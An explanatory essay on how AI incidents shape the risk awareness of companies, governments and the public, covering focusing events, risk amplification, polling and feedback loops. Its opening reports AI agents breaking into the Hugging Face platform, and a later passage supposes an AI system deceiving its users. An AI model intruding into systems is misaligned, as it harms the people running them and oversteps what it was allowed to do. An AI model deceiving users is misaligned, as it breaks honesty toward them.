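# How AI incidents change the risk awareness of companies, governments and the public

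## What is risk awareness, and how can it be measured?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or plainly could have. Incidents that become public can change how seriously people take the dangers of AI. The groups that matter most here are the companies that build AI systems, the governments that can regulate them, and the general public. In July 2026, for instance, AI agents from the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that uses other software to carry out tasks by itself.) The news gave AI companies a reason to re-examine their own agents, officials a reason to ask whether their laws covered such a case, and the public a reason to start thinking about AI agents.

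Risk awareness means how likely and how serious a group thinks a danger is, and how much attention the group gives it. People can think a danger is likely and still rarely think about it, as many do with large earthquakes. Political scientists call the attention part "salience", meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds and in the news at a given time.

People can also be aware of a risk without acting on it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Societies have since done surprisingly little of the stockpiling, wastewater monitoring and air filtering that would reduce the harm from the next pandemic. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), school shootings in the United States similarly draw intense political attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because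 rival advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

Governments and companies can also act on a risk before people become alarmed about it. The United States set up its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the accident as reinforcing safety rules that were already tightening. A company may hire safety staff because a law or a customer's contract requires it, whatever its managers believe about the risk. Public worry and new laws are therefore weak evidence of each other.

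### Incidents and near misses

A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, although some definitions of "incident" exclude near misses. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental organisation OECD, uses "AI incident" only for actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of the laws protecting them, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", and includes near misses in that category.

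That line suits a regulator who has to decide what companies must report. It suits the study of awareness less well, because people react to what an event reveals as well as to the damage. AI Impacts describes the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure, but the accident became one of the best-known events in the history of nuclear power. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems from other dangerous industries, and lists how far a risk must have turned into harm to be reported as one of seven design choices. Two databases with different thresholds will give different counts of AI incidents for the same year.

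### Focusing events and policy windows

The usual account of how an event gets onto a government's agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who set it out in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises his three "streams", which run through a political system more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should fix. The policy stream consists of proposals that experts and officials have worked out. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a large change can pass. Somebody usually has to push the proposal through, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

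The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is an example of this mechanism. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation, so the issue and the arguments over what to do about it were already familiar. Then the tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled ten million gallons of crude. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

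An event of this kind is a focusing event. Kingdon used the term loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience, and in a 2018 workshop paper the political scientist Thomas Birkland argued that this was too broad. Birkland had offered something tighter in 1997. On that definition a potential focusing event

- is sudden and relatively rare;
- does harm, or reveals the possibility of future harm;
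- concentrates that harm, actual or possible, on a particular place or community;
- reaches policymakers and the public at virtually the same time.

A researcher can check each of these without knowing what happened next. Birkland's word "potential" also matters, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

The definition excludes some major crises, such as COVID-19. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, found that the pandemic had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the media but was not a focusing event in the classic sense. It came on slowly and was not confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. Some AI harms would not meet the definition either. Job losses spread over several years are not sudden. If a company finds an incident in its own records and tells regulators privately, weeks before any journalist hears of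 it, regulators and the public do not learn of it at the same time.

Birkland found in 1998 that even a textbook focusing event does not automatically open a policy window. Later scholars have divided that window in two. Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues in which an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a separate "decision window" determines whether it becomes policy. Party numbers and veto powers matter more in the decision window. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether an incident "led to" anything arises because some people look at whether the agenda changed and others at whether laws changed.

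### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

People who worry about AI tend to speak of a "warning shot", an alarming event, short of catastrophe, that is taken as evidence of greater danger to come. However, AI Impacts quotes a definition that covers only global catastrophes that raise concern about worse ones. It distinguishes a warning shot from a "fire alarm", which makes it common knowledge that it is time to act and socially acceptable to do so, and from a "warning sign", which is any event that raises concern. It also notes that people use these terms inconsistently.

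*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* calls the idea of a warning shot viciously circular, since in practice the event that will convince people of a risk is whichever event convinces them. If an alarming incident changes no minds, one can always say that it was not a real warning shot, so the claim that warning shots change minds can never be proved wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing events based on features that were visible at the time, as Birkland does, and only then checking whether awareness rose.

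In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest (2023) focuses on the concern that results instead of the event that causes it. A risk awareness moment is the point after which the people who matter for a given measure are so concerned about extreme AI risk that drastic steps become possible, though not inevitable. Such steps might be national regulation, or agreements between countries or AI companies. Guest prefers this concept mainly because it leaves open what causes the concern, which might be a book or the failure of an AI system, and whether the concern arrives in one jump, in several jumps or gradually.

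The first reason has a historical precedent. AI Impacts lists the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, among the events that preceded a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms. The cloning harmed nobody and had little to do with modified crops.

Guest stresses that such a moment is not enough to ensure action. Adequate measures may be too hard to put in place quickly. People who have just grasped how powerful AI could become may decide that the benefits are worth the danger. Countries that would all gain from an agreement may fail to reach one because none trusts the others to keep it. Some groups may also never have such a moment, for example if AI advances too fast for the public to change its mind in time.

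The concept is hard to measure with, however, because a moment that only makes drastic measures possible may leave no trace. Guest had difficulty judging whether academic researchers had reached one. An open letter on AI had 1,404 signatories, many of them not academics in the field, while a single machine-learning conference had drawn 30,000 attendees in 2021. Guest also did not know what the signatories had thought a year earlier, and without that baseline nobody can tell whether awareness has risen.

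### Measuring the public

For the public, the baseline comes from poll questions repeated with the same wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, for example, reports answers from 1,320 people in June and July 2026 beside answers to the repeated questions from February and March. If an incident happens during a survey's fieldwork, the published average combines respondents who had heard of it with those who had not.

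The wording of a question can greatly change a poll's result. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were almost evenly split. Pew asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, and five times as many said they were more concerned. Both results can be accurate, because a person may like a chatbot and still fear future AI.

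Gallup tested survey questions about AI on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that people generally took "AI" to mean chatbots. Many refused to choose when asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, and one participant in India answered "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. The choice of headline figure can also be disputed. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attacks a Blue Rose Research survey for leading with opinions about a hypothetical superintelligent AI. ITIF has its own position in the argument over AI policy, but it is right that choosing the headline number is an editorial decision.

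These questions mostly measure judgement. The standard measure of salience is an open question about the most important problem facing the country, which Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series has asked for decades. In August and September 2026, 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology. A share this small could double without changing the rounded figure. The published table also has no separate line for AI, and someone afraid of losing a job to AI may well be counted under unemployment.

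The deeper weakness is in what the question asks. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed that it mixes how much people care about an issue with how badly they think things are going. In Wlezien's model, an issue's score for one person is

importance × |what the person wants − what the person gets|

Each issue's score is its importance multiplied by its gap (which may be raised to a power, if large gaps matter disproportionately), and the person names the issue with the highest score. Suppose a voter gives AI an importance of 0.2 and sees a gap of 5, for a score of 1.0. The economy has an importance of 0.4 and a gap of 2, for a score of 0.8, so the voter names AI. If prices then rise and the economic gap grows to 3, the economy scores 1.2 and the voter names it instead. The voter is no longer counted as naming AI, though nothing about AI or the voter's view of it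 has changed.

When more people name one problem as the most important, fewer may name others. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans naming an economic problem rose from 28% in July 2026 to 38% in August, then fell to 31% in September. Wlezien found that in Gallup data from 1945 to 2000, mentions of foreign affairs tended to fall when mentions of the economy rose, though mainly before 1973. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two questions drew strikingly similar answers and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) raised the possibility that some respondents name whatever seems to top the national agenda rather than their own concerns.

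Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports a survey that had people rate a list of issues. AI ranked only 29th of 39 but had risen faster than any other issue over the year. This method can detect changes in concern about issues that nobody puts first, which the open question misses. Polls reveal little, however, about how people will react to a future event. The Argument, an American magazine, draws a comparison with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

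### Measuring governments and companies

Researchers cannot poll a government in the same way, so they count what it does. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often the names of diseases such as Ebola and swine flu appeared each quarter in the *Congressional Record*, the record of statements on the floor of Congress, from 1995 into 2020. They compared these counts with the numbers of *New York Times* stories and human cases. The method would be easy to apply to AI, but it would have one large defect. Speeches about a disease treat it as a threat, while speeches about AI may warn about it or celebrate it, and a plain word count does not distinguish between them.

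Hearings, bills, budgets and enforcement each give some evidence of a government's risk awareness. A hearing shows that a committee thought the subject worth its time, though this may reflect the chair's interests more than the legislature's. Bills are easy to introduce, and most fail. Budgets are better evidence, because funding one purpose leaves less for others, but they are set on a yearly cycle. Enforcement depends on existing laws, so an alarmed agency with no legal power will look the same as a complacent one. A new statute doesn't prove that a government has understood an event, either. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters do little more than send extra funds to existing institutions. None of these measures captures what officials hear in classified briefings.

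Risk awareness is even harder to measure in companies, because they hold most of the evidence about themselves. Outsiders can look at the number of safety staff, delays to releases, published safety policies and the risks that a company discloses to investors. The number of safety staff depends on what the company counts as safety work, which may range from research on deceptive models to the moderation of offensive text. A delay costs money, so it is strong evidence if safety was the real reason, but companies also delay products that do not work well enough yet. Anyone can compare successive versions of a published policy, but policies record promises, and conduct has to be checked separately. Lawyers write risk disclosures partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a company may add a paragraph on AI because a rival was sued, even if its engineers' views have not changed.

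Public statements by companies need careful interpretation, because a company's warning about AI may be sincere and still be part of its lobbying. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues, who describe the largest technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs" that promote some problems over others and present their own products as the solutions. It also matters whose awareness is being measured. Guest observes that a safety agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be convinced, and a survey of staff would not show whether the leaders were.

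### Three linked variables

A single level of concern about AI, averaged across companies, governments and the public, would hide the degree to which a change in one group's awareness changes another's. This effect, here called coupling, is a large part of what needs explaining.

Signé reports a 2024 study of Congress in which Schiff compared public attention to AI on social media with policymakers' attention. Policymakers' attention followed the public's when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics, even though policymakers were paying more attention to ethics over the same period. An index combining the two subjects would show only rising concern. Separate measures suggest that the public influenced Congress on economic questions, while something else drove its growing attention to ethics.

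Government action can also reduce public worry. If a government passes an AI law after an incident, the gap between what people want and what they get narrows, in Wlezien's terms. Fewer people will then name AI as a problem, even if they care about it as much as before. In this reassurance effect, worry falls when people believe that someone has dealt with the problem, whether or not the law works. Because government activity rises while public worry falls, the average of the measures may barely change.

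Another reason to keep the measures separate is that they change at different speeds. A poll can detect a change in public mood within days, but a hearing takes weeks to arrange, a budget change has to wait until the next year, and a lawsuit can take even longer. A comparison made a month after an incident therefore tends to show an alarmed public and an idle government. Two years later, when court cases are under way and news coverage has moved to other topics, the same comparison may show a calm public and an active government.

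## Why do some incidents draw far more attention than others?

An incident can only change the views of people who hear about it, and the number of deaths is a poor guide to how many people hear about an incident. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared the number of deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with the coverage each cause received from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. Terrorism killed 16 people that year, and its share of *New York Times* coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths.

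The three outlets differ in their politics but made very similar choices, so partisanship explains little of the mismatch. Our World in Data points to novelty instead. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would never change, while each attack or plane crash is a new story about specific people. Readers click on those stories, which gives editors a reason to publish more of them.

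### Memory, dread and signal value

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It works when the examples they remember are a fair sample of what happens, but fails when some events are much easier to remember than others.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of an American civic group to estimate how often people die from each of 41 causes. The participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some causes and underestimated others that were equally common. The researchers traced this to differences in how often people come across a cause of death and how easily they can remember or imagine it. Warning participants about these biases did not enable them to correct their answers.

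People react very differently to accidents that are equally easy to picture, which availability does not explain. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described two qualities that shape how people see a hazard, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard most when it seems uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and find it most unfamiliar when it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood. An accident involving a technology with both qualities has high "signal value", meaning that people take it as evidence about what else could go wrong.

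*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little public disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory can cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control.

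It can be reasonable to react more strongly to an accident when the technology is new, because the accident should change a sensible person's estimate of the risk much more. If a technology has had 100 known accidents, another raises the count by 1%, but if it has had only one, another doubles the count.

Signal value also makes it hard to calculate an accident's social impact from its death toll. One common proposal made the impact of an accident that kills N people proportional to N^α, with α greater than 1 so that large accidents count for more. If α is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people has an impact of 1,000, while 100 accidents that kill one person each have a total impact of 100. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, published in 1984, argued that no function of N alone is adequate, partly because accidents are also signals of future trouble. Three Mile Island shows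 the problem, since it killed no one and any such formula would therefore put its impact at zero.

### The social amplification of risk

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain how an event that experts consider minor can have large social and economic effects. They called the process the social amplification of risk. First, information about the event spreads, and then people and institutions respond to it.

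In the 1980s, for example, Switzerland found bacteria in its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, recalled it and ordered 200 tons burned. News of such an event reaches most people through a series of "amplification stations", such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a new version.

The selection of which risks get attention can begin before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when the public was very worried about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also releasing the chemical into the air. So from the start, the public heard about contaminated food and water but not about the air.

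News coverage can then increase concern in several ways. Heavy coverage keeps attention on one hazard and reminds people of earlier failures, and Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring statements in the coverage could cancel out the frightening ones. Public disputes between experts make people wonder whether anyone understands the danger. Dramatic predictions and symbols, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear power, make a disaster easier to imagine.

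People next compare reactions to the news with friends and colleagues, consider what the event means for things they value, and decide whether to accept the risk or do something about it. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that researchers knew relatively little about these informal networks. Online forums have since made some of them visible. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes users pointing one another to existing discussions to confirm their worries about chatbots, and combining separate complaints into predictions of wider social damage. These posts show how people discuss a risk, but not how worried they were before joining the discussion.

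The responses produce secondary effects. French cheesemakers at first celebrated their Swiss rivals' trouble, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. Other secondary effects include lawsuits, higher insurance costs, protests, new regulations and distrust of similar technologies. People also react to these effects, so the consequences can spread to companies and places that had no part in the original event.

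Official reassurance can also backfire. If regulators say a contaminant in drinking water is very low-risk compared with other dangers, people may conclude that the regulators do not care about those it will harm.

### Hazards that go unnoticed

The same process can reduce concern, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples from 1988 include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in buildings. The public showed relatively little interest in these dangers, although they were well documented. Some attenuation is unavoidable because people couldn't function if they paid full attention to every risk, but it can also delay protective measures.

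Many AI harms are easy to overlook. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. Whoever runs the database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Biases at each filter multiply. For example, if a dramatic incident has a 90% chance of passing each filter and an undramatic one has a 50% chance, the dramatic one has a 53% chance of passing all six and the undramatic one has less than a 2% chance.

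The paper gives an example of an incident that receives no public attention. In a country where English is not the main language, a credit-scoring model penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to bring a case, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Gradual harms are also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that emotional dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion by one rarely produces a single event to report. Incident databases therefore partly record what attracted attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that one prolific contributor can submit many of the reports on an incident, so the databases do not measure that attention well.

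### Is there a true level of risk?

The word "amplification" suggests that a correct level of concern exists and that society exaggerates it. The main criticism of the framework, which Steve Rayner and Arie Rip made as early as 1988, is that often nobody knows the correct level. Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, add that experts may disagree and are sometimes wrong. If so, calling a public reaction "amplified" means taking a side in the dispute.

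Kasperson and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They denied that there is such a thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, and suggested that public reactions could correct technical assessments that were too narrow. But their examples depend on expert estimates. Public indifference to radon counts as attenuation only if the scientists who consider radon dangerous are right.

Busby and Onggo instead treat amplification as an accusation that groups make against one another. They ran interviews and focus groups with farmers, mothers of young children, virologists, journalists and others about animal diseases that can infect humans, such as bird flu. Participants tended to keep their own view of the risk and find reasons why other people exaggerated it or played it down. Some thought the media sensationalised bird flu, while virologists in particular thought journalists understated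 it out of ignorance. Busby and Onggo had expected lay people to correct their first impressions when they heard from experts, but found no evidence that they did.

They then built a computer simulation in which the public and a risk manager each discounted the bias they perceived in the other. This drove their views of the risk considerably further apart. In some versions, public anxiety remained higher indefinitely after the outbreak ended.

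Another objection is that the framework portrays the public as too passive. A report for Britain's safety regulator, HSE (2001), concluded that people actively combine news with personal experience and other knowledge. It found the framework useful for raising research questions, but not for explaining the effects of a varied media.

AI in particular lacks an agreed baseline of risk against which to judge reactions to incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and Chhun, 2026) points out that a count of incidents cannot measure risk unless researchers also know how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents get reported. Self-driving cars are an exception because companies must report crashes and researchers can divide these by the distance driven, which makes it possible to ask whether people overreact to a crash. For most other AI incidents,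 it is safer to say that attention rose or fell than that it was too high or too low.

### Evidence from competing news

It is hard to prove that attention affects decisions, because serious events tend to attract both news coverage and government action. In a survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely followed it. But people in dangerous areas may have more reason to follow the news and to worry.

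Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief*, found a way to separate the effect of news coverage on relief from the effect of a disaster's severity. They studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, and checked whether American television news covered each one and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief. They then compared disasters that happened when little else was in the news with disasters that happened when other events filled the airtime. The Olympic Games, for example, take up airtime but do not make a foreign flood any worse, so if relief falls during the Games, the loss of news coverage is a likely reason.

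They also measured competition from other news by how many minutes broadcasts gave their top three items. An extra 2.4 minutes reduced a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by 5 or 6, a substantial reduction given that only about a fifth of all disasters received relief. A disaster during the Games needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

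Television coverage affected relief most in borderline cases. The largest disasters received relief whether or not they were covered, and many small ones would have received none either way. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that made the news only when there was little other news, the estimate was about 70 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error.

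The Olympics might instead have distracted the officials themselves. Eisensee and Strömberg tested a version of this by leaving out the four most politically charged Games, and the effect on relief was just as strong. They also found no sign that disasters during the Olympics or busy news periods were less severe. The study is therefore good evidence that attention can change a government's decision independently of the harm done. But the decisions were small and quick. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000, whereas a new law needs many more people to agree.

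Coverage also depended heavily on the type of disaster. A food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano for the networks to be equally likely to cover it. An eruption is sudden and spectacular, while a famine develops slowly.

### Which AI incidents stand out?

These findings suggest that four features affect how much attention an AI incident gets. The first is who was hurt. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said on a conference panel that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" (reported in Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). An identifiable victim who can speak to journalists will also get more attention than thousands of people who each lose a little.

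Whether people can name a culprit also affects how much attention an incident draws. Busby and Onggo cite research that found organisational misconduct is typically the largest influence on amplification. Blame is often unclear in AI cases, because one company may build a model, another may put it into a product and a user may misuse it. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute told the same panel that causes are especially hard to prove when harm arises in private conversations with a chatbot.

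A failure that people can picture is easier to report and remember. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) includes a case in which software translated a social media post saying "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the user. A biased credit scoring system is much harder to picture, even if it affects far more people.

Finally, an incident has more signal value if it looks like part of a pattern. People could see the mistranslation as a quirk, because most already know that translation software makes mistakes. If an AI system deceives its users, the company may call this a bug it has fixed, while critics may see it as evidence about every system built the same way. A second, similar case makes the company's explanation harder to believe, and may also be more newsworthy. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were around 7% more likely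 to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent within the previous three days, the opposite of the "disaster fatigue" they were looking for.

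## How does concern pass between companies, governments and the public?

An incident seldom alarms companies, governments and the public equally. People who see a frightening news story may start worrying that day, while the company involved may regard the event as a bug its engineers have already fixed. But each group pays attention to what the other two do, so an incident that at first alarms only one can eventually change the views of all three.

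### The six directions of influence

The public influences governments mainly through elections. Politicians who expect voters to punish inaction have a reason to call hearings and propose laws, whether or not they share the voters' worry. Wlezien and Soroka, in a paper that grew out of a 2003 seminar, pointed to many studies showing that policy corresponds to public opinion, almost all of them about the United States. The pressure is weaker on subjects that decide few votes. Americans rarely name technology as the country's most important problem, so a candidate probably still risks losing more votes over rising prices than over AI.

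A country's institutions affect how worried the public must be before the government acts. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) presents a computer model of the links between public opinion, climate policy and the climate. One setting, called status quo bias, determines how large a majority must favour a change before policy moves, and how fast it then moves. If the setting is high, concern can spread for years with little effect on the law.

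Governments influence companies through liability and the threat of new laws. A court can make a company pay for harm it caused, and a lawsuit can also force the company to hand over documents about what its managers knew. Managers who expect a strict law in two years may change a product now, because redesigning it later would cost more. This pressure can change a company's conduct without changing anyone's beliefs, since a company will usually obey a rule that its engineers think is pointless. It may still raise awareness indirectly, because staff hired to comply with a law will look for problems and may find some that the managers did not know about.

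Companies influence governments because they know the most about their own systems, and officials depend on them for information. A company can use a private briefing to warn of a danger or to argue that a proposed law is unnecessary. Existing laws also affect who lobbies. Moore and colleagues cite Texas, where early policies helped create a wind power industry that could then lobby to keep and extend them. In other cases, a small policy change provoked established companies to fight any further change. An AI law that required outside testing might have both effects, because testing firms would want more required tests and developers that had to pay for them might want fewer.

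Companies can raise or lower the public's concern by what they disclose. If a company publishes an account of its own failure, people may learn of a risk that nobody outside the company could have discovered. The company usually adds that it has fixed the problem, which reassures readers who trust it. Companies also have a reason to disclose little, because one that reports ten incidents looks more dangerous than a rival that reports none. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) describes a similar problem inside companies, where nobody wants to report an injury if it would cost all the workers their bonus for a long period without injuries.

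The public can put pressure on companies directly, as customers, employees and investors. Users can cancel subscriptions, and engineers in demand can refuse to join a company they think reckless. This pressure works badly when customers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, or when a company sells mostly to other businesses. It can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong, as it did the French cheesemakers after the Swiss recall. Companies therefore have a reason to care about their rivals' safety, and American nuclear operators set up a joint safety body after Three Mile Island.

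Governments influence the public whenever they act visibly on a risk, but the direction is hard to predict. People may take a new law as evidence that the danger is real, or as a sign that they can stop worrying. Moore and colleagues include the first possibility in their model as the expressive force of law, in which people infer from a law what others in their society approve of. They cite studies that found such effects on attitudes, behaviour or perceived norms after smoking bans, COVID-19 lockdowns and the legalisation of gay marriage. In their model, passing a climate policy can therefore increase support for climate policy.

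### Reinforcing and damping loops

These influences form loops, because a change in one group's concern can affect the other groups and then return to affect the first. In a reinforcing loop, a rise in the first group's concern leads to a further rise. For example, worried voters might push a legislature to hold a hearing, where lawmakers might publish a company's internal emails that worry voters further. In a damping loop, the initial rise leads to a later fall, as when the reassurance effect follows a new law.

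The best evidence for a damping loop comes from research on government spending. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The model is

R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy the public would like, P is the amount it has, and R is how much more it wants. If the government does more, P rises and R falls, even if P* has not changed. If an incident raises P*, R rises and stays higher until the government raises P by the same amount.

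Wlezien tested this with surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and on five social areas. Net support for more spending was the percentage who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". From 1977 to 1991, a 1% rise in the money Congress approved for defence, after inflation, went with a fall of 2.7 percentage points in net support for more defence spending, other things being equal. Net support also tended to rise by about 11.5 points a year when neither defence funding nor attitudes to the Soviet Union changed. Congress therefore had to increase funding by about 4.3% a year (11.5 ÷ 2.7) to keep net support from rising.

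The analysis had only 15 yearly observations, but the effect was nearly as large when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the biggest increases. The effect was much weaker for social programmes. People mostly did not respond to what Congress spent on a particular area, such as education. They did respond to total social spending, but a 1% rise reduced net support by only 0.18 points. Wlezien suggested that people knew less about these budgets because the news seldom covered them in detail.

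AI policy probably resembles the social programmes more than defence, because few people follow the details of technology law. If so, voters may respond to a general impression that the government is doing something about AI. A law against faked videos could then reduce the demand for rules on AI agents, even though it would not make agents safer.

The thermostat and the expressive force of law are compatible, even though the first predicts that a new law will reduce demand for action and the second that it will increase support. After a smoking ban, for example, someone may come to believe that smoking in restaurants is unacceptable, and for that reason be satisfied with the law as it stands. The thermostat supports only part of the reassurance effect, because it measures the wish for more policy than there is now, not worry. People who stop asking for new AI laws may be just as afraid of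 AI as before.

The thermostat model also holds only if people notice what the government has done. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes later work in which Soroka and Wlezien found that television and newspapers gave a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responded to it. But Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the model describes partisan issues, while opinion follows different patterns on nonpartisan issues and those that reflect a long-term change in values. If AI does not become a partisan issue, public opinion about it may not follow this model.

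Voluntary rules can create another damping loop. Suppose a new law would cost a company $500 million and its managers think the law has a 10% chance of passing, so the expected cost is $50 million. Then an incident raises the chance to 40% and the expected cost to $200 million. If the company can adopt voluntary rules that cost $80 million and reduce the chance to 20%, its total expected cost falls to $180 million, so the rules are worth adopting. They were not worth it before the incident, because even removing the threat entirely would have saved only $50 million.

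These figures are invented, but they show why companies might adopt voluntary rules soon after an incident and lose interest in them later. Once legislators have turned to other issues, the company gains little by keeping the rules. Strict voluntary rules might reduce the risk more quickly than a law could, while vague ones might reassure legislators without making anything safer.

Competition weakens the effect of concern on a company's conduct. A company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and its managers can often truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. A law that binds every company removes this excuse, so managers might support a rule that they would never adopt alone. Competition between states is harder to deal with because no government can impose a rule on the others.

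Fear of a foreign rival can also displace other concerns. In Wlezien's data, when a growing Soviet threat made Americans want more defence spending, they wanted less social spending. Changes in how much social spending they wanted had no measurable effect on their support for defence spending. If two governments think they are racing to build powerful AI, each one's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. This is also a reinforcing loop, but it increases fear of losing the race, which may leave less attention for accidents.

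### An illustration with invented weights

A small calculation shows how such loops can change the length of time that concern lasts. Let F, G and P be the risk awareness of companies, governments and the public, measured as points above normal (P no longer stands for policy). Each month, every group keeps some of its own awareness and picks up some from the others:

- new F = 0.5F + 0.3G + 0.1P
- new G = 0.1F + 0.6G + 0.2P
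- new P = 0.1F + 0.1G + 0.7P

The weights were invented without using data. With these weights, the public forgets most slowly, and companies are more sensitive to governments than to the public.

Suppose an incident raises public awareness to 10 and has no direct effect on companies or governments. After one month, companies are at 0.1 × 10 = 1, governments are at 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the public is at 0.7 × 10 = 7. Repeating the calculation gives the figures below. The last column shows public awareness in a second version, in which government concern leads to action that reassures the public.

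| Month | Companies | Governments | Public | Public, with reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.70 | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 2.84 | 4.09 | 3.27 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.23 |
| 6 | 2.23 | 2.34 | 2.50 | 1.07 |

Government awareness peaks in month 3 and company awareness in month 4, while public awareness falls from the start. Someone who looked only at opinion polls would think concern about the incident was fading just as it was peaking among officials and managers.

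After the first few months, all three scores shrink by nearly the same factor each month. This factor, the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix, is 0.9 because each group's weights add up to 0.9. If every group had an awareness of 1, every group would have 0.9 a month later. At this rate, awareness halves about every 6.6 months. If the public kept 0.7 of its awareness each month and heard nothing from the other groups, its awareness would halve about every 1.9 months.

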